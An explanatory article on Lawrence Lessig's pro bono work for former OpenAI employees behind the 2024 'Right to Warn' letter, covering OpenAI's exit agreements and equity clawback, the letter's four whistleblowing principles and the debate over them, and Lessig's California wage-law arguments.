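# Lawrence Lessig's Pro Bono Representation of the OpenAI "Right to Warn" Signatories

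## How did Lessig come to represent the OpenAI employees?

Lawrence Lessig is a professor at Harvard Law School and the founder of Creative Commons, an organisation that campaigns for public access to copyrighted work. In mid-2024 he represented, pro bono (without a fee), a group of former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, who wanted to speak publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Their contracts with the company limited what they could say, and American law gave little protection to employees whose warnings did not concern illegal acts.

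Whistleblower laws forbid punishing people for certain reports of wrongdoing or danger. Lessig told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that traditional protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. In 2024, hardly any law governed how frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, the few that build the most capable models, should handle the risks of those models. An employee could therefore think a model was dangerous without being able to point to a broken law. A "right to warn" would fill that gap by letting employees report serious risks, even lawful ones, without retaliation such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of equity. The phrase comes from an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's central AI laboratory, published on 4 June 2024. Lessig's clients overlapped with these 13 signatories but were not the same group.

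### The exit papers

OpenAI gave its staff equity in the form of "profit participation units", which vest over time. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned by working there, and a person who resigns ordinarily keeps it.

According to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post by a lawyer who worked from press reports, one line in OpenAI's employment contract required anyone leaving to sign a "general release" or give up even vested units. OpenAI sent the termination documents when the person left. The blogger Hasnain quotes the separation letter, as reported by the news site Vox, which said the departing employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

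Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who saw the release, described its terms in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred signers from criticising the company, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which barred them from revealing its non-public information. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

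Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the ban on criticism would have covered even criticism based entirely on publicly known facts. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees also had little time to find a lawyer, because the long and complex termination documents expired after seven days.

In *Call for Attorneys*, a lawyer considered the arrangement unenforceable but warned that the analysis relied on general contract principles, without research into California law. As lawyers commonly use the term, a general release gives up the right to sue over things that happened during the job, and it does not normally include a lifelong ban on criticism. A company that wants new promises from somebody must also normally offer something new in return, and the vested units already belonged to the employee. The post allowed that the arrangement might be enforceable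 if the employment contract defined "general release" in an unusual way, or if OpenAI offered something extra, such as its own promise not to disparage the departing employee.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. By his account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) retells in *OpenAI #8*, this happened just before his first equity was due to vest, and the company offered him close to a million dollars of it if he signed the exit documents. He refused. The offer was unattractive, but it was new money for silence, whereas staff with vested units stood to lose what they already had.

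A clause that would fail in court can still keep people quiet if nobody challenges it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a web forum post, reports that OpenAI had barred hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company, and that many current employees did not know this. They did not know because the secrecy clause prevented those who had signed from warning them.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

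Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He told Roose that in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety," and that Altman appeared to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

According to his statement of 4 June, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI then asked him to sign papers with a non-disparagement clause. The papers and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that the freedom to speak later was worth more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

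Roose put the equity at roughly $1.7 million. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, gives a range of $1.7 million to $2 million from later press estimates. In a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. If the $1.7 million and 85% figures are both right, the family was prepared to see its net worth fall from about $2 million to about $300,000.

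By refusing to sign, he avoided additional obligations when he left, but he was still bound by the confidentiality duties in an earlier agreement. "I did sign something when I joined the company," he wrote in the same discussion. So he could call OpenAI reckless, but he could not safely disclose the internal facts that might have persuaded a sceptic. In June, for instance, the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, pressed him for specific examples, and he answered that it was "tricky" to give them.

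### OpenAI's retreat in May 2024

Kokotajlo's comment spread quickly on social media. On 17 May, Vox published the first full report on the exit agreements, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). According to AIWI, Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication.

Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the episode one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and wrote of the clawback provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

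Vox's second report, on 22 May, made it harder to accept that OpenAI's leaders had not known about the terms. It drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, some signed by Altman and by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. In a leaked message to staff, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier, which would be around the time Kokotajlo left. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know, which goes a little further than the evidence, since executives sign papers they have not read closely. But the signatures do show that the people who now professed surprise at the terms had signed documents containing them.

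OpenAI then formalized its promises in a memo telling former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company also undertook to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had made the same promise to them. That exception covered the kind of clause that the lawyer in *Call for Attorneys* had identified as the way to make such an agreement enforceable.

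It is unclear how many former employees OpenAI released. O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, says the company released all of them, but this overlooks the mutual clauses. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* reports that the emails went to some former employees and that few people had publicly confirmed getting one. AIWI counts five who have disclosed a release, while a forum estimate suggests that more than 500 people may have signed. The small number of disclosures is weak evidence that few people were released, because those who were might not want to announce it.

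Kokotajlo kept his equity, as he confirmed that same month. Accounts that say he forfeited it reflect what he expected in April. If the 60 days began when he resigned, they had not run out when OpenAI changed its position.

All of this happened before the signatories published their open letter on 4 June. OpenAI had already given up the threat to vested equity, at least on paper, so the letter did not cause that change. But the confidentiality agreements from the start of employment were still in force, and, as Bullock and Arnold point out, the company's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to write such contracts.

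### Lessig's offer

Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork, in remarks that Gazetteer SF quotes, that after the Vox story "this lawyer, Larry Lessig, offered pro bono services", and that he accepted. The group grew as Kokotajlo, its first client, referred other people who were contacting him to Lessig, telling them, "If you feel similarly to me, here's a good lawyer". Vox published on 17 May and Roose reported on 4 June that the group had retained Lessig, so the engagement began between those dates. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's team on the risks of powerful AI, both left the company in May, and Roose writes that their exits galvanised other former employees to speak out.

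A commenter on *Call for Attorneys* questioned why former OpenAI staff needed free legal help, arguing that they could afford their own lawyers and that firms representing employees had probably contacted them already. Another participant replied that many people who have signed such agreements want a quiet life and will never question them, so free legal work might bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. The reply seems the better argument, and it fits Kokotajlo's position, since most of his family's wealth was the equity in dispute. In June, after Altman's apology, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that his clients still feared legal liability if they spoke out. He declined to say how much of a risk he thought Kokotajlo was taking.

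Lessig had relevant experience, having earlier acted for Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents about the platform's harms to society and accused the company of putting profits ahead of safety. Gazetteer SF says he represented Haugen, while Roose says he "advised" her. The complaint about OpenAI was much the same, in that insiders saw a technology company putting growth before safety. But Haugen's case rested on internal documents, while Kokotajlo kept to his confidentiality duties and argued that public information was enough to show the danger.

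### Who the clients were

Lessig had ten clients when he wrote about the representation in a CNN opinion article in June 2024. A week later he had 15, all of them former OpenAI employees according to Gazetteer SF.

Seven of the 13 signatories were former OpenAI employees, five of them named and two anonymous. If Lessig had 15 clients who had all left OpenAI, at least eight of them had not signed the letter. However, the same article wrongly describes all six anonymous signatories as former employees, when four still worked at the company, so it may also have counted current employees among the 15 clients. Even then, at least four clients had not signed, because only 11 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees.

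Lessig appears to have represented only some of the employees behind the letter. AIWI writes that he represented "the group" behind it, but he represented "some of those employees" according to the description of a June 2024 podcast episode, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024). The podcast description deserves more weight because Lessig took part in the episode. Neither source credits him with writing the letter. O'Brien names Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI engineer, as its organisers and does not mention Lessig.

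Kokotajlo is the only person whose own statements establish that he was a client in 2024. It is unclear whether the other clients included anyone still working at OpenAI. Roose describes a group of nine current and former employees and then reports that "they" had retained Lessig, but the passage is mainly about the former employees. Current employees had the strongest reason to keep any such arrangement secret, since those who signed the letter did so anonymously for fear of retaliation.

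There is no evidence that either Google DeepMind signatory, Ramana Kumar or Neel Nanda, was a client of Lessig's. Nanda had less need of a lawyer than most, because he said when he signed that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employer.

It is less clear whether Lessig represented William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024 and signed the letter under his own name. The two appeared together on 3 July 2024 in Big Technology Podcast's *What the Ex-OpenAI Safety Employees Are Worried About* (2024), but the episode's description does not call Saunders a client. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Lessig filed a motion in April 2025 on behalf of twelve former employees who wanted to submit a brief in Musk's case against the company. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers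 Oppose For-Profit Transition* lists Saunders and Kokotajlo among the twelve, along with two more signatories, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright. Lessig was therefore acting for Saunders by April 2025. He may well have been doing so the summer before, but a filing in a different dispute ten months later cannot establish that, nor can it show whether the other eight people named on the brief were his clients in 2024.

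## What did the Right to Warn letter ask for, and how was it received?

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that employees of AI companies were among the few people who could tell the public about certain dangers. Its 13 signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles that would make it safer for them to do so.

### The argument

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with the risks of AI, which range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. It relies on nine earlier statements listed in its references, three each from AI companies, governments and other experts, rather than trying to prove the risks itself. OpenAI, for example, had written that it would operate "as if these risks are existential", which made it hard for the company to dismiss the letter's starting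 point.

The signatories wrote that AI companies held a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely different harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, none to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

The signatories doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome those incentives. OpenAI, whose nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, was the obvious example, though they gave none. Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit, Altman returned five days later, and most of the old board left.

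That left the staff, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower law had the gap that Lessig had also described. TIME contrasted this with finance, where the US government protects people who report violations and sometimes gives them a share of the fines.

The legal part of the argument is well supported. A year later, Bullock and Arnold judged California's whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, and it covered only reports of lawbreaking. They also point out that federal employees and railroad workers were already protected when they reported some dangers that broke no law. The signatories were therefore asking AI companies for a kind of protection that some other workers already had.

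Some signatories said they feared retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his firing from OpenAI, which thezvi summarises, suggests why. He says that he shared a memo about poor security with the board, that human resources formally warned him for it, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The main official reason for the firing was a leak, which he disputes. OpenAI had not responded when thezvi wrote about it, but if his account is accurate, even raising concerns with the company's own board was risky.

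### Who signed

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names:

- Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI
- Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind
- Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind

All six anonymous signatories were from OpenAI, four current employees and two former. Nobody working there at the time signed by name. As thezvi notes, the eleven OpenAI signatories were a small fraction of everyone who had worked there, although fear of retaliation would have kept the number down regardless of how many colleagues agreed with them.

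TechRepublic attributed the letter to current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the list of signatories includes no current employees of Anthropic, a rival AI company, and only one former employee, Nanda.

Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter without signing it. Russell told the trade publication The Drum, in remarks that AIWI quotes, that it was "quite brave and effective", particularly because it came from the inside.

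### The four principles

The principles are promises for companies to make voluntarily. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains them by the kind of information each covers. He defines confidential information as anything non-public about a company. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are a narrower category within it, consisting of knowledge of how the company's systems work that would help a competitor copy them. He concedes that the principles are "not fully precise" and would need more detail in practice.

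For example, suppose a company runs ten tests of whether its new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. It publishes the seven reassuring results, withholds the three alarming ones, and releases the model. Every published figure is correct, and no law requires the company to publish the rest. An engineer who ran the tests thinks the report misleads the public.

The letter's first principle asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers more than taking equity away. OpenAI employees could sell their equity only with the company's permission, in sales that it arranged, so a critic could keep the equity and still be unable to turn it into money. CNBC, as quoted by thezvi, reported that in at least two of these sales former employees could sell up to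 $2 million, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would exclude critics from selling.

The published principle covers only risk-related criticism. The wording in Saunders's commentary has no such limit, perhaps because he worked from an earlier draft.

Under this principle, the engineer could leave the company and say publicly that seven tests are too few to support its confidence in the model. She could not mention the other three, because their existence is confidential.

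Under the second principle, the company would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise risk-related concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wants the report to reach insiders and outsiders at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest can evaluate it. The independent organisation would have to keep the details secret, but it could tell the public that it had received several worrying reports about a particular issue. His example of a bad process is a phone line to one board member who can identify callers and may want to keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

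The engineer could send all ten results through such a channel, but she might not stay anonymous. If only four people had seen the three alarming results, the company could make a good guess at who had reported them.

Under the third principle, **open criticism**, the company would also let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders reads this as permitting them to reveal confidential information that is not intellectual property. In his example, a company openly says in internal discussions that it does not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could repeat that in public because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. An employee would be misusing this freedom by complaining about a manager over matters unrelated to the systems.

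The engineer could now tell the public that the company had run ten tests and left out the three worst results, but she would have to withhold technical details that could help a competitor. The company might object that its test methods were intellectual property too, and the letter does not say who would settle that disagreement.

The fourth principle asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, employees would keep their freedom to take their concerns to the public.

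Saunders describes a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee reports one, waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. If the engineer did the same, the company could not fire or sue her for disclosing the three results. The principle would not protect her if she ignored an adequate channel and posted everything online on the first day. But she could go to the press immediately if the company offered only a hotline to its own managers.

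The third principle has a condition about trade secrets that the fourth does not repeat. Saunders says the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern, which by his definitions includes trade secrets. This makes it the most demanding of the four.

Without these promises, the engineer would have little protection. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case in which a company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. They think it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and they doubt that the law would help an employee fired for confidentially reporting it to a government agency. The engineer's position is even weaker because her company published no false figures.

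### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". In her statement, she neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

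AIWI dates OpenAI's hotline to April 2024, about two months before the letter, so it was not a concession to the signatories, though Platformer's mention of it could suggest otherwise.

The anonymous hotline was also only part of what the second principle requires. None of the June coverage indicates that reports went to regulators or an independent organisation. The committee was not independent either. Saunders told TIME that Altman felt the need to sit on every group that might oversee him, including this one. *OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’*, a CNN report by Kelly, quotes Ziegler's view that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. Ziegler wanted a culture and processes that let employees speak out "in targeted ways".

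### The press and the missing details

Much of the coverage focused on OpenAI, although the signatories addressed their requests to all advanced AI companies. Kevin Roose's article in The New York Times, which Platformer quotes, included Kokotajlo's charge that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can. On the PBS NewsHour segment by Bennett and Hudgins, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn said the employees' complaint was that OpenAI pursued profits and market share too aggressively. Allyn called extinction a hypothetical risk and pointed to deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation as harms already happening.

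Ziegler was milder when he spoke to the Associated Press, saying he had not feared speaking out internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021. He said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all frontier AI companies to accept more oversight. He listed unfairness, misuse and job losses among the group's concerns, alongside catastrophe. The AP also reported that several signatories, including Ziegler, had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose causes include mitigating the worst potential effects of AI.

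TIME's interview with Saunders was further evidence that OpenAI's promises in May had not ended the fear of speaking out. He had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and although OpenAI had since told him it did not intend to enforce it, he still thought the interview might cost him access to equity worth millions of dollars.

Newton complained in Platformer that the group offered few details. The only specific allegation he found in Roose's article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. He acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain why the charges felt thin, but he also objected that such letters barely described what safe development would look like in practice.

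The agreements address only the first of these objections, because they could stop someone from describing a failed test but did not prevent anyone from proposing tests a company should run. Newton preferred a 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner published the same day, but still concluded that people inside AI companies should be able to talk about the risks they see.

The computer scientist Kristian Hammond was harsher in *The Open Letter*. Hammond had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled that the letter was about non-disclosure agreements. Hammond thought the former employees should simply speak out and accept the consequences, since they were smart people who would always find other work. This underrates the risk. Hilton pointed out, in a statement that thezvi reproduces, that an employee who disclosed confidential information could be fired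 and then sued for damages. Hammond also discusses only former employees, although four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI.

The letter contains no new evidence of danger at any company. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about. Readers could not tell from the letter whether the other signatories were holding back something serious, so it works better as an argument for changing the rules than as a warning about a particular model.

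### Achiam's "carte blanche" objection

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought the signatories were asking for far too much freedom to disclose. In posts that thezvi quotes, he called the spirit of the letter sensible and agreed that some whistleblower protections had to exist, but wrote that the proposed policy would "in effect give safety staff carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

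Achiam worried that confidential information from a frontier laboratory could be dangerous in itself, even if the person who released it meant well. He also worried about trust. In his account, the leaders of AI companies had let employees warn publicly about catastrophe if they didn't disclose confidential information. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive discussions if the researchers might go public with what they learned. In another post, quoted by TIME, he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation".

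He would have accepted a narrower policy that protected discussion of risk that revealed no confidential material. That would give the engineer little more than the first principle would. She could call the published report thin but not reveal that three results were missing.

Hilton said in his statement that this matters because AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders have no good way to check whether the companies keep them. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, was thorough and well drafted. But he said the teams that carry it out might get too little time to do the work properly, and if the company broke a commitment, an employee could turn only to the company itself.

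"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for. Their principles cover only concerns about risk, and employees would have to avoid unnecessary disclosure. They would also have to first use an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, if the company offered one. Saunders's example of what not to do is an employee who ignores an existing anonymous process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

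Achiam's point about the employee's own judgment was stronger. The letter does not define an "adequate" process or the point at which one has "failed", so employees who want to disclose would have to judge this themselves. OpenAI's hotline apparently fell short of the second principle, so if the company had adopted the fourth principle in June 2024, its employees could have gone straight to the public. The letter also makes no separate exception for hazardous information, such as the exact instructions that led the engineer's model to plan an attack. It relies on employees to leave out what the public does not need. Bullock and Arnold, who support stronger whistleblower laws, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

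A company could have greatly narrowed this freedom by building a good channel, and encouraging companies to do so seems to be much of its purpose. thezvi argues that companies, or at least OpenAI, would probably not create a process that people actually used unless they faced consequences for failing to. Saunders thinks employees should never need the fourth principle if the other processes are fair and responsive.

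Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered Achiam's point about trust from experience. Colleagues had invited her into discussions about product launches, knowing that her ethical concerns might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but not that colleagues would be as open with someone who might later speak to a reporter. TIME noted that Achiam's argument depended in part on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events had called into question. Nanda put the burden on the companies, saying that any laboratory trying to build AGI "must prove itself worthy of public trust".

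thezvi took a position between the two sides. He denied that the fourth principle gave employees carte blanche, but thought that putting it fully into practice would do more harm than good, partly because no promise not to retaliate would be credible. He wanted companies to adopt the first three principles properly and, at a minimum, not to sue or blacklist people who sounded the alarm. In a grave enough case, an employee should break confidentiality and accept the consequences. Under that compromise, the company could still fire the engineer for disclosing the three results. Former employees would gain the most from it, because they have no job at the company to lose, while current employees, who know the newest models best, would still be taking a serious risk.

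## What did Lessig argue on the group's behalf?

Between June and November 2024, Lessig argued publicly that the rules should change because employees are a check on dangerous technology, the law does not protect them when a danger breaks no rule, and AI companies will not police themselves. He also made the narrower claim that California employment law already protected his clients, because it barred OpenAI from withholding equity its staff had earned.

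### Employees as a safety check

On the day the letter came out, Roose (2024) quoted Lessig as calling employees "an important line of safety defense". Lessig said this defense would be lost if they could not speak without retribution. The letter was based on the same idea.

Roose's article included an example involving a joint "deployment safety board" that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

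Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, a denial Newton mentioned in Platformer. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. So the one specific allegation Newton had found in the article was largely correct.

The episode supports Lessig's argument because a former employee gave the public a more accurate account than the company's spokesman did, but it does not show that the test was dangerous. Kokotajlo was also repeating what others had told him, and insiders often know only part of a story.

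AIWI reports, in a single sentence, that Lessig compared right-to-warn protections to fire alarms in schools. The comparison works well for the start of a warning, because a pupil who smells smoke can set off the alarm without the head teacher's permission or proof that anyone broke the fire code.

The fire alarm analogy works less well for what happens after the alarm is raised. Firefighters can search a school in minutes, and a false alarm only interrupts a lesson. Nobody can check so quickly whether an AI company is heading for a disaster. A company also cannot make information secret again once an employee has published it, which was part of Joshua Achiam's objection to the letter. The analogy therefore suits the letter's second principle, an anonymous channel to people equipped to investigate, better than it suits disclosure to the press.

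### Dangers that break no law

The Bing test also illustrates Lessig's point that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. The companies had set up the safety board themselves, so an employee who wanted to report Microsoft for bypassing it would have struggled to name a law that Microsoft had broken.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which Bullock and Arnold singled out, has the same limit. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that it covers reports made inside the company as well as to the government.

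Federal whistleblower protections are spread across separate laws. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) lists protections attached to statutes on tax evasion, money laundering, foreign bribery, and Medicare and Medicaid fraud. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, told the outlet that the United States has no general law regulating technology, so any protections come from these other regulations.

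Employees with a safety concern may therefore have to present it as something else. Lessig's earlier client Frances Haugen did this by claiming that Facebook had misled investors, which let her use the protections available through the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that someone who reported a company for lying to investors about its AI risks might have some protection. But the employee has to guess in advance whether the concern is financial enough to qualify. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that a potential whistleblower does not want to "go out on a limb" over that question.

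Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who specialises in whistleblowing, thinks existing law offers broader protection. He told TechTarget that an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact should be covered by the "public policy exception", a court-made rule that lets employees sue when their dismissal violates public policy. In his view, the developer would not have to prove that the law was actually broken.

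California courts, however, require the public policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an aircraft parts inspector lost his job after complaining that his employer was shipping defective parts. The state's supreme court let him sue because federal aviation regulations supplied the public policy. An AI engineer in 2024 had few comparable safety rules to cite. Kohn himself told Bloomberg Tax that existing law would miss the "vast majority" of issues raised by developing technology, and that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not. Lessig's description of the gap seems right, at least for most of the dangers the signatories had in mind.

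The scope of a right to warn is harder to define if it doesn't depend on illegality, because a judge can't look up what is dangerous the way they can look up what is illegal. Lessig discussed the right's potential scope on the Lawfare podcast with Frazier and colleagues on 25 June. If the right covered every worry about a product, it would protect trivial complaints, but requiring proof that catastrophe was likely would exclude almost everyone.

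### Vested equity as wages

About a week after the letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, and that a company cannot take them back when an employee leaves unless the employee agrees to new terms that allow it.

Lessig compared vested equity to wages a worker has already earned, saying "I get to walk away with the wages I got". A company cannot withhold a departing worker's wages until she promises never to criticise it, because the money is already hers. On this view, Kokotajlo's vested units, worth about $1.7 million, were pay for work he had already done, and OpenAI was threatening to keep his wages when it gave him 60 days to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose the units. Lessig said the point "seems pretty clear" and expected the company to eventually clarify it.

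If the units were wages, California's Labor Code would help a good deal. Section 202 gives an employer at most 72 hours to pay the final wages of someone who resigns, and section 219 prevents employers from using contracts to avoid such rules. Section 206.5 forbids an employer to require a "release of a claim or right on account of wages due" before paying those wages. A release obtained that way is void, and the employer commits a misdemeanour.

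Section 206.5 is narrower than Lessig's principle because it covers releases of legal claims, not non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI's exit papers contained both, so a court that struck down the release would still have to decide whether the ban on criticism was enforceable. In *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix* (2009), a California appeals court also allowed releases where the two sides disputed in good faith whether the employer owed the wages. OpenAI could have argued that there was such a dispute over its units, because courts have not treated all equity as wages.

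The case most helpful to OpenAI is *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999). Bajorek had agreed to give back his profits from stock options if he joined a competitor within six months of using them. He joined one within that time, and IBM sued. The federal appeals court for California and other western states sided with IBM, holding that options were not wages under the Labor Code. The court reasoned that wages are "amounts" paid for labour, while an option is only a contractual right to buy shares. Federal courts do not have final authority over California law, but in spring 2024 a California appeal court also held, in *Shah v. Skillz*, that stock options were not wages.

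The word "options" therefore didn't help Lessig's argument. OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which gave them an interest in the company's future profits rather than a right to buy shares at a set price. That looks more like profit-sharing, and the California Supreme Court said in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) that wages include incentive pay such as bonuses and profit-sharing plans. But nobody could know what OpenAI's future profits would be, so a court might decide that the units, like options, were not "amounts."

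*Schachter* creates another difficulty. Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take part of his pay in discounted shares that he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, lost the shares and sued. The court ruled against him because he had not met the condition for earning them. Kokotajlo was in a better position because his units had vested. But OpenAI's contracts already required a departing employee to sign a general release or lose even vested units, so OpenAI could reply that signing was another condition for fully earning them.

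The reply has some force, but it stretches *Schachter*. Staying for two years is part of the work an employer pays for, so one can naturally say that someone who leaves early has not earned the reward, but signing away legal claims after the job has ended is not work. The original condition also mentioned only a general release, so it does little to help OpenAI defend the lifelong ban on criticism that it added when people left.

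Lessig's argument was plausible but not "pretty clear". A court would have to accept that profit participation units were wages, that vesting was enough to earn them, and that the wage rules invalidated a promise of silence as well as a release. The first point was open. Kokotajlo had a good case on the second. On the third, he might have done better with the ordinary contract argument that OpenAI had offered nothing new in return for his promise.

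Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* is more pessimistic about his position, saying that the law gave him little protection and that the company backed down in response to media coverage. This is a fair account of how he kept the equity, since no court ruled on it. Lessig was talking about what OpenAI was entitled to do, so the account does not refute him. Still, an employee deciding whether to risk most of the family's savings would need to know how long it would take to enforce a right to the equity, and how much it would cost.

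Lessig's wage argument concerns whether employees keep their units. Saunders's remaining worry was whether they could sell them, and even if Lessig was right, the argument would not have given critics access to the company's equity sales.

The argument also does not affect the confidentiality agreements that employees signed when they joined. Lessig objected to OpenAI demanding a new promise from employees in return for pay they had already earned. Kokotajlo had promised confidentiality in 2022 in exchange for his job, and a ruling that his units were wages would not have changed that agreement.

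Gazetteer SF reported Lessig as saying that Kokotajlo was "free to talk". This meant that Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI, but the company could still try to sue him for revealing non-public information, whoever owned the units.

### "Every legal option"

Lessig would not say how much legal risk Kokotajlo was taking. "I can't tell you the advice that I'm giving them," he told Gazetteer SF. We can infer little from his refusal about how strong he thought his clients' position was, because a lawyer could hardly have answered otherwise. Calling the risk serious would have frightened his other clients and shown OpenAI where he thought they were weak, and calling it small might have encouraged someone to disclose too much.

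Kokotajlo's allegation about Bing shows why the question was delicate. It concerned the internal dealings of OpenAI and Microsoft, which his confidentiality agreement may well have covered.

Lessig said he was looking at "every legal option", including suing OpenAI if necessary to protect the former employees' right to criticise it. He hoped the company would instead free them from the worry of lawsuits. He said the aim was to get "the freedom Daniel is talking about", by "legislation, or litigation".

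A lawsuit would have been hard to start, because after OpenAI's promises in May few potential clients could show they had lost wages. Lessig could have asked a court to declare the old agreements unenforceable, but OpenAI would probably have answered that it had already released most people from them, so there was nothing left to decide. The unresolved disputes were over access to equity sales and the confidentiality agreements, where the wage argument was weakest. The threat of a lawsuit may have been most useful for pressing OpenAI to put its promises into firmer terms.

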